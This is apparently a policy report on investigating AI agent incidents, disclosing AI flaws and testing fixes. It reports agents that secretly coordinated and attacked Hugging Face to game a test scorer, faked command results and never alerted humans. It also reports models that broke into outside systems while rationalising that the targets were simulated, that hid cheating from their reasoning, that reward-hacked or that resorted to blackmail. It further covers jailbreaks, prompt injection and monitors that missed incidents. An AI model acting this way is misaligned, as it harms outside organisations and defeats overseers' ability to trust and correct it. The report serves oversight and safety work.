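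Suppose the logs contain no hidden instruction, the agent's reasoning shows that it took "sort out" to mean "buy", and the approval software stopped recognising that shop's checkout page after an update a week earlier. The unclear request, the misinterpretation, the card access and the software fault were all necessary for the purchase to happen. The company should probably repair the approval software first, because that fault could also let through bad purchases with other causes. It should also ask why nobody tested the update, a question the tree doesn't cover unless someone adds a branch for it.

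Engineers can attach probabilities to a fault tree. If the agent wrongly attempts a purchase in one of every 1,000 jobs and the approval step fails one time in 50, an unauthorised purchase happens about once in 50,000 jobs. This assumes that the agent gives up when the approval step blocks it. A safeguard can be much weaker against an agent that keeps trying. If the agent tries 20 shops, and each attempt independently has a one-in-50 chance of getting through, at least one attempt would succeed about a third of the time, raising the rate to about one in 3,000 jobs.

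### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Investigators can test an explanation by giving the agent the same job again, but the agent may act differently the second time. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, the web pages may have changed, and the developer may have updated the model. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to identify the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the random seed, the starting number for the random choices.

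Investigators may not be able to reproduce a rare failure even with a perfect copy of the original conditions. If an agent makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 runs, an investigator who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. It would take roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reruns are more useful for comparing conditions. An investigator could run the printer job 1,000 times with the original wording and 1,000 times with "list some options, but don't buy anything". If unauthorised purchases were much rarer with the second wording, the original wording probably contributed to the incident.

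### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This "chain of thought" can show an investigator a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But it does not always match the process that produced the action, and training can make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. Such penalties can lead the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

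Asking the model afterwards to explain its actions has similar problems. If the investigator asks "Why did you buy the printer without permission?", the question suggests an answer. The model may produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. An explanation is more credible if it predicts what the model does when the conditions change.

### Which records survive

Investigators can test these explanations only if someone has kept the evidence. Full activity logs can contain medical questions, private messages and passwords, which are good reasons to delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

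If records are kept only briefly, the evidence of an incident can be deleted before anyone notices it happened. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, while searching records of its own test and training runs. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and its records had been kept for only 30 days, the evidence would probably have been gone.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. Developers would keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Public reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the full versions. This seems a sensible compromise, although customers with the most sensitive data are the most likely to want no logs kept.

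The records must also show who acted. If the agent used the manager's account, the shop's records would look the same as if the manager had bought the printer. The agent would be easier to identify if it had its own account. Investigators could then use timestamps and session numbers to match the shop's records to the developer's logs, without revealing the user's name to everyone who reads them.

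### What OpenAI let outsiders investigate

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach used these methods on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal investigation into what the agents did, why the safeguards failed and how to prevent another breach. CrowdStrike's job was to validate key findings and help identify improvements.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

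The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, it covered contextual factors and cognitive errors much better than system factors. It also left management decisions to be covered in OpenAI's own report, which the outside investigators neither saw before publication nor checked.

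Within these limits, the investigators had a lot of access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

The outside investigators could not rerun the model mainly responsible for the breach because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a cautious way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept the investigators from testing whether different instructions would have changed the outcome.

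OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' public report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report had more than 100, and removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the public report said otherwise.

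### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had started with an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the test requires. The agents could still produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and most hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would get them past this check.

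OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The attack therefore depended partly on a false belief that the agents formed from the published paper about the test. This cognitive error combined with a contextual factor, the impossible tasks. Neither explains why the agents were willing to attack another company to get a better score.

The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on the agents' written reasoning. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

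Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

They also found more evidence of a missed warning. A transcript from 26 June showed an agent taking control of an internal service and finding messages from other agents. Rebuilding the service on 6 July erased those messages, but agents were exchanging new ones within about 20 hours of the tests resuming. OpenAI had repaired a weakness in the service but had not removed the impossible tasks or the agents' ability to communicate.

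### How reliable these findings are

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected partly by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would exaggerate how many agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, which makes a large hidden group of participants unlikely.

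The records still aren't enough to estimate how likely any given agent was to join the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covered only those that had used the message board. More than 90% of the board's established users joined, but they were a small and unusual group.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained command results that the agents had faked. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Keeping logs where agents can't edit them would not fully solve this, because an agent can fake a result before it is logged. Investigators need a second source, such as network traffic or the victim's records.

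Another weakness is that AI did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the three investigators could not have read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of its actions, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no evidence that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

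The main sequence of events is probably correct, because thousands of messages and two companies' accounts support it. The percentages for motives and intentions are much less certain.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation.

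In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic used several methods to examine Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the model's reasoning | It clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions | Models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour |
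| Show the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time | They judged 79% of it to be from real systems | The copies lacked the context of the original task |
| Interrupt the task with questions | It admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time, or 27% when told its answer was private | The wording affects the answer |
| Change the evidence and rerun part of the task | At one point, signs of a real network made it much more likely to say the target might be real, but no less likely to continue | The rerun cannot perfectly recreate the original conditions |
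| Examine activity inside the model | Weak signs that it was less sure than it claimed | The tools can produce false explanations |

Together, these results make a simple mistake look unlikely. The model could recognise the evidence but usually explained it away when it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A blunt statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route.

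In July, Anthropic treated it as a hopeful sign that an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. The model may have stopped the first time by chance, which researchers could not have learned from the original transcript alone.

Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, which is consistent with the new diagnosis. A fault tree would put the open connection and the model's recklessness under the same AND gate, meaning the incidents required both, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Anthropic searched its training data for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one.

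Anthropic's investigation examined causes in more depth than the outside inquiry at OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic could rerun its models. It also published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic was investigating itself, and it too relied heavily on AI to classify the results. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the targets as simulated. METR had the same problem with analysis software that accepted the agents' reasoning.

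Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for an upcoming outside investigation by METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has agreed to an eight-week investigation, with the option of an extension and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

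### Whether to create a permanent investigator

These outside inquiries took place only by invitation. GovAI proposes making independent investigation of serious incidents compulsory, and Dixon and Frase propose giving the work to an independent agency. The case for doing so is strong, but the agency would need substantial powers and would be hard to staff.

OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could examine, and they needed its approval for their questions. A permanent investigator could choose both the period and the questions. It could also interview a company's staff, order the company to preserve its logs and a secure copy of the model, and publish its conclusions without the company's permission, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after an air crash.

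Relying on companies to invite investigators can also influence what the investigators write. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face this pressure.

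Legal compulsion could discourage the kind of help that OpenAI's staff gave, which a law can't easily require. They explained how they had assembled the data, and the company invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps. Employees who expected a fine or a lawsuit might answer only through lawyers. Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings over blame, and an AI investigator would probably need similar rules.

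**Trade secrets.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance. That inquiry was about how much AI speeds up research, not about an incident, but the concern is legitimate because a public account of how a model was trained could help a competitor build a more dangerous one. The company also has an interest in hiding embarrassing details, so it would be better for the investigator to decide what to publish after hearing the company's objections.

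An existing regulator or safety institute could take on investigations more quickly than a new agency, but a regulator may have approved the safeguards that failed or ignored an earlier report. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skills, but it could hardly investigate the July incident independently, because it was running the tests in which models exceeded their limits. A separate body could examine the government's decisions as well as the company's.

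The six days of investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing. Ten investigations of that size a year would cost $4 million before salaries, which is more than NASA spends on processing all its aviation safety reports. This is still small compared with the revenue of the largest AI developers, and a levy on them could pay for it. The law would have to fix the levy in advance so that a company could not reduce the budget after a critical report.

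Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical knowledge to investigate AI incidents thoroughly. Few people have this knowledge, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments usually do. METR's involvement with both OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that few organisations can do this work. A permanent body could borrow specialists for each case, including engineers from the company involved, as long as its own staff decided the findings. It would also need AI tools that did not come from the company under investigation, and secure machines to run them on.

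A government could start with a small team that investigates only the most serious incidents, such as an agent breaking into another organisation. The duty to preserve evidence should apply more widely and come first, since an investigator appointed months later can't recover logs that a company has already deleted.

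## Disclosing flaws before they cause an incident

Coordinated disclosure is a way to get a flaw repaired before it causes harm. The person who finds the flaw privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. This practice is well established for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, such as the one OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July 2026, but it works less well for flaws in AI models themselves.

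### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking program lets strangers read patients' records without logging in. The process normally has five steps:

1. The researcher sends the program's maker a private report that explains how to reproduce the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.
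2. The maker triages the report, which means checking that the problem is real and new and deciding how urgent it is.
3. Engineers write and test a fix.
4. The maker, or another authorised organisation, gives the vulnerability an identifier in the CVE list.
5. The maker releases the fix with a public notice, and the researcher can publish the details.

A publication deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, normally allows 90. Many security teams follow *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), including when several companies must act together.

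A CVE identifier only names a vulnerability. For example, EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is CVE-2025-32711. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, identifiers let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage could follow. Under version 3.1, the booking flaw scores 7.5 ("high") if anyone on the internet can read all the records but not change them. If the attack worked only after a staff member clicked a link, the score would be 6.5 ("medium"). Version 4.0 calculates scores differently.

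Two international standards cover the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company communicates with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing notices, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and fixes the vulnerability internally.

### Why AI flaws fit this process badly

The booking program will normally show the records every time someone repeats the researcher's steps. A rare AI failure may not reappear when a triage team repeats the steps, so the team could see nothing wrong and close the report.

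Engineers can often trace a software vulnerability to a few lines of code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single number is the mistake. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but this usually only makes the flawed behaviour rarer. It is therefore unclear when the flaw counts as fixed, and so when the researcher who found it may publish.

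The CVE programme has had to decide which AI flaws should receive identifiers. Its AI working group drafted a playbook on the question and, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), thinks most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models. NVIDIA argues that bias, memorised data and susceptibility to manipulation are statistical properties of models and don't qualify as vulnerabilities. In its view, if an attacker exploits one of them, any identifier should go to the application that failed to control access.

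That approach suits EchoLeak, because Microsoft could change its product. It is less useful when one model's behaviour causes problems in hundreds of applications, because separate identifiers would not show that the problems share a source. It also excludes harm that occurs without an attacker, such as dangerous medical advice. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that helps run the CVE programme, has a category for weaknesses in how software prompts language models. Only 32 vulnerability records use it, while the CVE list grew by about 48,000 records in 2025.

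A flaw in one model can also affect other companies' models, since developers use similar data and training methods. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, how to tell whether a vulnerability generalises is an open research question. A researcher who finds a flaw may therefore not know how many companies to warn.

### Three failures in 200 trials

Suppose a researcher gives an AI email assistant the same message from a stranger 200 times. In three trials, the assistant sends the stranger a private document. The researcher has to decide whether this is a reportable flaw or an occasional mistake that the developer already expects.

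The observed failure rate is 1.5%, but 200 trials give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

The researcher also needs to know what the developer has promised. If the developer says the assistant never shares documents without permission, one confirmed failure contradicts that claim. If the developer has published an expected failure rate, the researcher can calculate how likely the result would be at that rate.

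| Claimed failure rate | Expected failures in 200 trials | Chance of at least three failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 50 | 4 | 76% |

Three failures are strong evidence against a claim of one in 1,000, but they are quite compatible with one in 100.

This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the message in advance. If the researcher had tried 50 messages, each with a true failure rate of one in 200, about four of them would have produced at least three failures by chance. Reporting only the worst one would exaggerate the problem. The researcher should test the chosen message another 200 times and say how many others they tried.

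Whether to report a flaw also depends on its consequences. If the assistant handled a million such messages a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 leaked documents a day. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker who made 46 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher should therefore report the behaviour, even if the developer had predicted a failure rate of one in 100. If the assistant had instead been rude in three of 200 replies, the problem would probably be too minor to report.

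The developer may use a stricter test. OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time for attacks that hijack an agent through text it reads. Ten trials of such an attack would almost certainly reveal the behaviour, while ten trials of the email assistant would reveal its problem only about 14% of the time. OpenAI's threshold makes reports much easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger.

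A useful report would include the exact message, the numbers of trials and failures, the model's version and settings, and whether the researcher used a website, an app or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most collected only the model's name or left other details to a free-text box.

### The open bug bounty of 2024

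A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference took part in an early bounty for general flaws in a language model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), they filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. They deliberately wrote claims that OLMo could not meet into its documentation, so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Judges from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, assessed whether each report was important, had enough evidence and contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the trials in which the model behaved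 well.

The judges had a heavy workload because each report was a small scientific argument that needed its own review. They sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the report contained only one example of a known type of failure. Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is often enough for a report.

To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a single interesting example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) to collect the $50 payments. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for individual jailbreaks. This frustrated one security engineer, who still went on to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350 in all.

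Some reports required specialist knowledge to judge, such as whether a chemical was dangerous or illegal. Others depended on the whole system rather than the model. While reviewing reports, the judges discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The documentation implied that OLMo supported this use, so the judges changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. That may have warned responsible users, but the model could still give the same advice. If flaws are defined entirely by the documentation, a developer can reduce their number by promising less in it. A serious risk to users should be reportable regardless of what the documentation permits.

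### What companies accept in 2026

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies addressed AI flaws, they mostly accepted reports of those that resembled ordinary security problems. 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection. Fewer accepted reports of harmful output (45%), jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%), which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

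Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content. Many companies therefore excluded the type of flaw that most often led to public harm.

OpenAI broadened its policy in March 2026 with a public bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. The bounty covers hijacked agents and other harmful agent actions, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is understandable for a team that has to fix the flaws it pays for, but it could exclude serious flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

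Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions. The program covers jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anyone can report a universal jailbreak of this type through a separate form.

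Companies also need a way to rank jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks has five levels, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

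A jailbreak's level can fall over time even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been serious. The same result would score 0 now, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. This makes the scale useful for judging current danger, but it covers only deliberate misuse in cybersecurity, so it would not help to rank the false legal advice from OLMo.

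### Safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test a company's product without permission can violate anti-hacking law or the company's terms of service. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not clearly cover a researcher who studies bias or harmful answers.

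HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over it. This is separate from HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research, and a company can adopt either or both.

Under HackerOne's guidance, a strong safe harbour automatically covers good-faith research, including work done before the researcher files a report. The company offering it can't withdraw it retroactively. The company also shouldn't decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and if they disagree, they should refer to accepted practice.

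Until 7 May, when it moved vulnerability reports to a public bounty, Anthropic (2026) had a policy that gave researchers less certainty. Anthropic promised not to sue over good-faith research that followed the policy, but it alone would decide which research qualified ("in our sole determination"). The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, though it invited people to email jailbreaks to another address. Because the promise covered only research that complied with the policy, a researcher could reasonably have wondered whether it covered work on jailbreaks.

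A promise not to sue also gives researchers little protection if the company can still close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that protects researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow published rules. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators. Requiring good faith seems right. The researcher who tested the email assistant should be protected if they used their own accounts and made-up documents, but not if they collected strangers' documents to make the report more impressive.

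No company can waive another company's rights or bind a prosecutor. A researcher who tests an AI agent connected to other services may therefore need permission from each of them. Legislation could protect researchers more broadly, but companies can offer them clear contractual protection now.

### Warning several developers

If the email researcher finds the same behaviour in assistants from three companies, they may have to fill in three forms that require different information and have different rules on publication. Under its former policy, Anthropic asked researchers in this position to send a separate report to each affected organisation.

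*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared centre to coordinate disclosure. Many of the same people developed FLARE-AI, a reporting system that puts part of this plan into practice. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE.

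The 12 systems surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations, but only three let people report anonymously. Developers showed little sign of passing reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

The FLARE-AI reporting form has only six required fields. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and then see only the relevant questions. They also indicate whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, they can download a standard report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

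This would save the email researcher time, but the three companies would still need to agree on a publication date. If one fixed the problem in a week and announced the details, attackers could use them against the other two. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so another organisation would have to follow up with the companies and negotiate a date.

CERT/CC already does this for software and accepts reports about AI systems. MITRE collects reports of attacks on AI from any vendor, but its form has 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues conclude that people who report AI flaws don't yet make full use of such coordinators, and that many AI researchers don't know they exist. Giving CERT/CC the staff to handle more AI flaws would probably be quicker than setting up a new centre. CERT/CC would still need people who can judge statistical evidence and flaws with no attacker, because much of its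 traditional work involves neither.

There is also little evidence so far that a common form leads to more repairs. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws and helped improve it. Its developers leave to future research whether it affects the number of reports or the speed of triage.

### Too many reports to check

AI is also increasing the number of reports about ordinary software. In spring 2026 the security engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new CVE records for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

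Participants at a CVE Program forum on 30 July described duplicate reports, false alarms and long AI-written submissions that hid the useful details (CVE Program, 2026). Volunteers who maintain open-source software struggled most. Speakers asked researchers to send short reports with evidence and, where possible, a proposed fix.

Gamblin warned against treating the growth in records as a catastrophe. It can mean that people are finding and documenting more existing problems, and only a small fraction need urgent action. But volunteers still have to check the false alarms.

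The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' software. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company must notify the software's maker before disclosing the vulnerability publicly. The company should also propose a fix where possible. If the maker cannot assign identifiers, the AI company may assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, unless another authorised organisation has already done so.

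Three days is very little time for a volunteer to understand and fix a complicated flaw. The pilot also tells companies to minimise the time users are exposed without a fix, so they should treat 72 hours as the minimum wait for a record, not a deadline for the fix.

### Whether to publish AI flaws

Publishing the details of a flaw lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on companies to act. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of software patches. But McGregor and colleagues point out that the same details can help attackers exploit flaws that developers have not yet fixed.

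For ordinary software, a deadline is a reasonable compromise because the maker can usually write a patch in time and users can install it. This may not be true of an AI flaw. If a jailbreak works against several models and no developer can fully stop it, publishing the method after 90 days could help attackers for a long time. But keeping the flaw secret until there is a complete fix could mean users never learn about it.

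CSET's *Securing AI* argues that disclosures about machine learning should do more to inform users. It favours publishing working demonstrations of attacks because organisations often adapt AI systems to their own needs, and so may have to try an attack to find out whether it affects them. This is a good reason to give a demonstration to an organisation that runs its own model. The argument is weaker for customers of a hosted assistant, who can't repair the model and mainly need to know what to stop trusting it with.

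Anthropic's confidentiality rules protect against premature publication, but they go too far by covering jailbreaks indefinitely, even after they have been fixed. Other developers and independent researchers may need details of these jailbreaks to test their own systems, so Anthropic should not be able to block publication permanently.

A warning can leave out the instructions for an attack. The makers of the three email assistants could tell customers which versions are affected, how serious the problem is and which settings reduce the risk, while sharing the test message only with one another, a coordinator and vetted researchers. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the companies should warn customers immediately. Otherwise they could agree on a date after which the researcher could publish the warning, even if one company had done nothing. The test message should stay private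 for longer if releasing it would help attackers more than defenders.

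## Turning reports into safer AI systems

A report makes an AI system safer only if it leads to a change that works. For example, the email assistant sent a stranger a private document in three of 200 trials. Its maker can respond in several ways, and some fixes will last much longer than others.

### From the report to a tested fix

The maker's engineers first reproduce the fault. They send the assistant the same message 1,000 times and count, say, 15 leaks. They use this rate to work out how many trials they will need after the fix, since a short test can miss a rare fault.

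The engineers then apply a fix and run another 1,000 trials. If there are no leaks, the true leak rate is probably below 0.3%. That could still be too high for a widely used assistant, in which case they need far more trials or a second safeguard.

The fix may also have taught the assistant to recognise only that one message. People who have not seen the fix should write new versions of the message, with other wording, languages and pretexts. The engineers also need to test ordinary requests, since an assistant that refuses to send any document would pass every leak test.

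Finally, the case becomes a regression test, which runs before every new release to check whether the fault has come back. Engineers should keep some of the new versions of the case out of the training data, because otherwise the assistant could pass the test by memorizing them.

### Five kinds of fix

| Fix | Example for the email assistant | How long it lasts | Most useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
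| Instructions | Tell it to ask before sending files to a new contact | Until someone runs the model without them, or an attacker talks the model out of them | Repeat the trials in every product that uses the model |
| Filter | Train a separate program to recognise and block such messages | Until attackers find messages that look different | New versions of the attack, and ordinary messages |
| Further training | Reward the model for asking first | Until later training weakens the habit | Regression tests on every new version |
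| Permissions or infrastructure | Remove its ability to send files without a click from the user | Until someone restores the access or the agent finds another route | Have testers try to get around the block |
| Company procedure | Give one person the authority to switch off file sending | As long as staff follow it | Unannounced drills |

Instructions are the quickest part of an AI system to change. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding product, cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its usual rate in research tests. Even a small rate matters when a company runs many agents. If 3,000 of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack, reducing the rate to 1% of its original level would still leave 30 that do.

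Further training is slower, and the training tasks can themselves cause the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February after a model showed signs of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

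Anthropic later tested whether such repairs matter by training a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't think they are its only cause. The repairs were incomplete, partly because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

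A model can also pass an old test and fail in a new situation. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but it also describes other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. A regression test for blackmail would catch the return of that behavior but would probably miss the other failures.

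### What a stricter filter costs

In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and restored access on 1 July.

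The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic did not say how many. To see why that number matters, suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Old filter | New filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 90% | 98% |
| Share of good requests blocked | 0.5% | 1.5% |
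| Harmful requests that get through | 100 | 20 |
| Good requests refused | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 15% | 6% |

The new filter stops 80 more harmful requests a day and refuses 9,990 more harmless ones, or about 125 for each extra harmful request it stops. That may be worth it to keep people from building biological weapons, but not to prevent rude jokes. The filter also slows a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to get past the old filter and 50 to get past the new one, which gives the company more chances to notice and close the account.

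*Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at fixed limits on false alarms. It uses a 5% limit for comparison with earlier work and a 1% limit as a more realistic one for a working product. The new filter in the example would fail the 1% limit. It is sensible to set the limit before testing a repair, because almost any filter can catch more attacks by refusing more requests overall.

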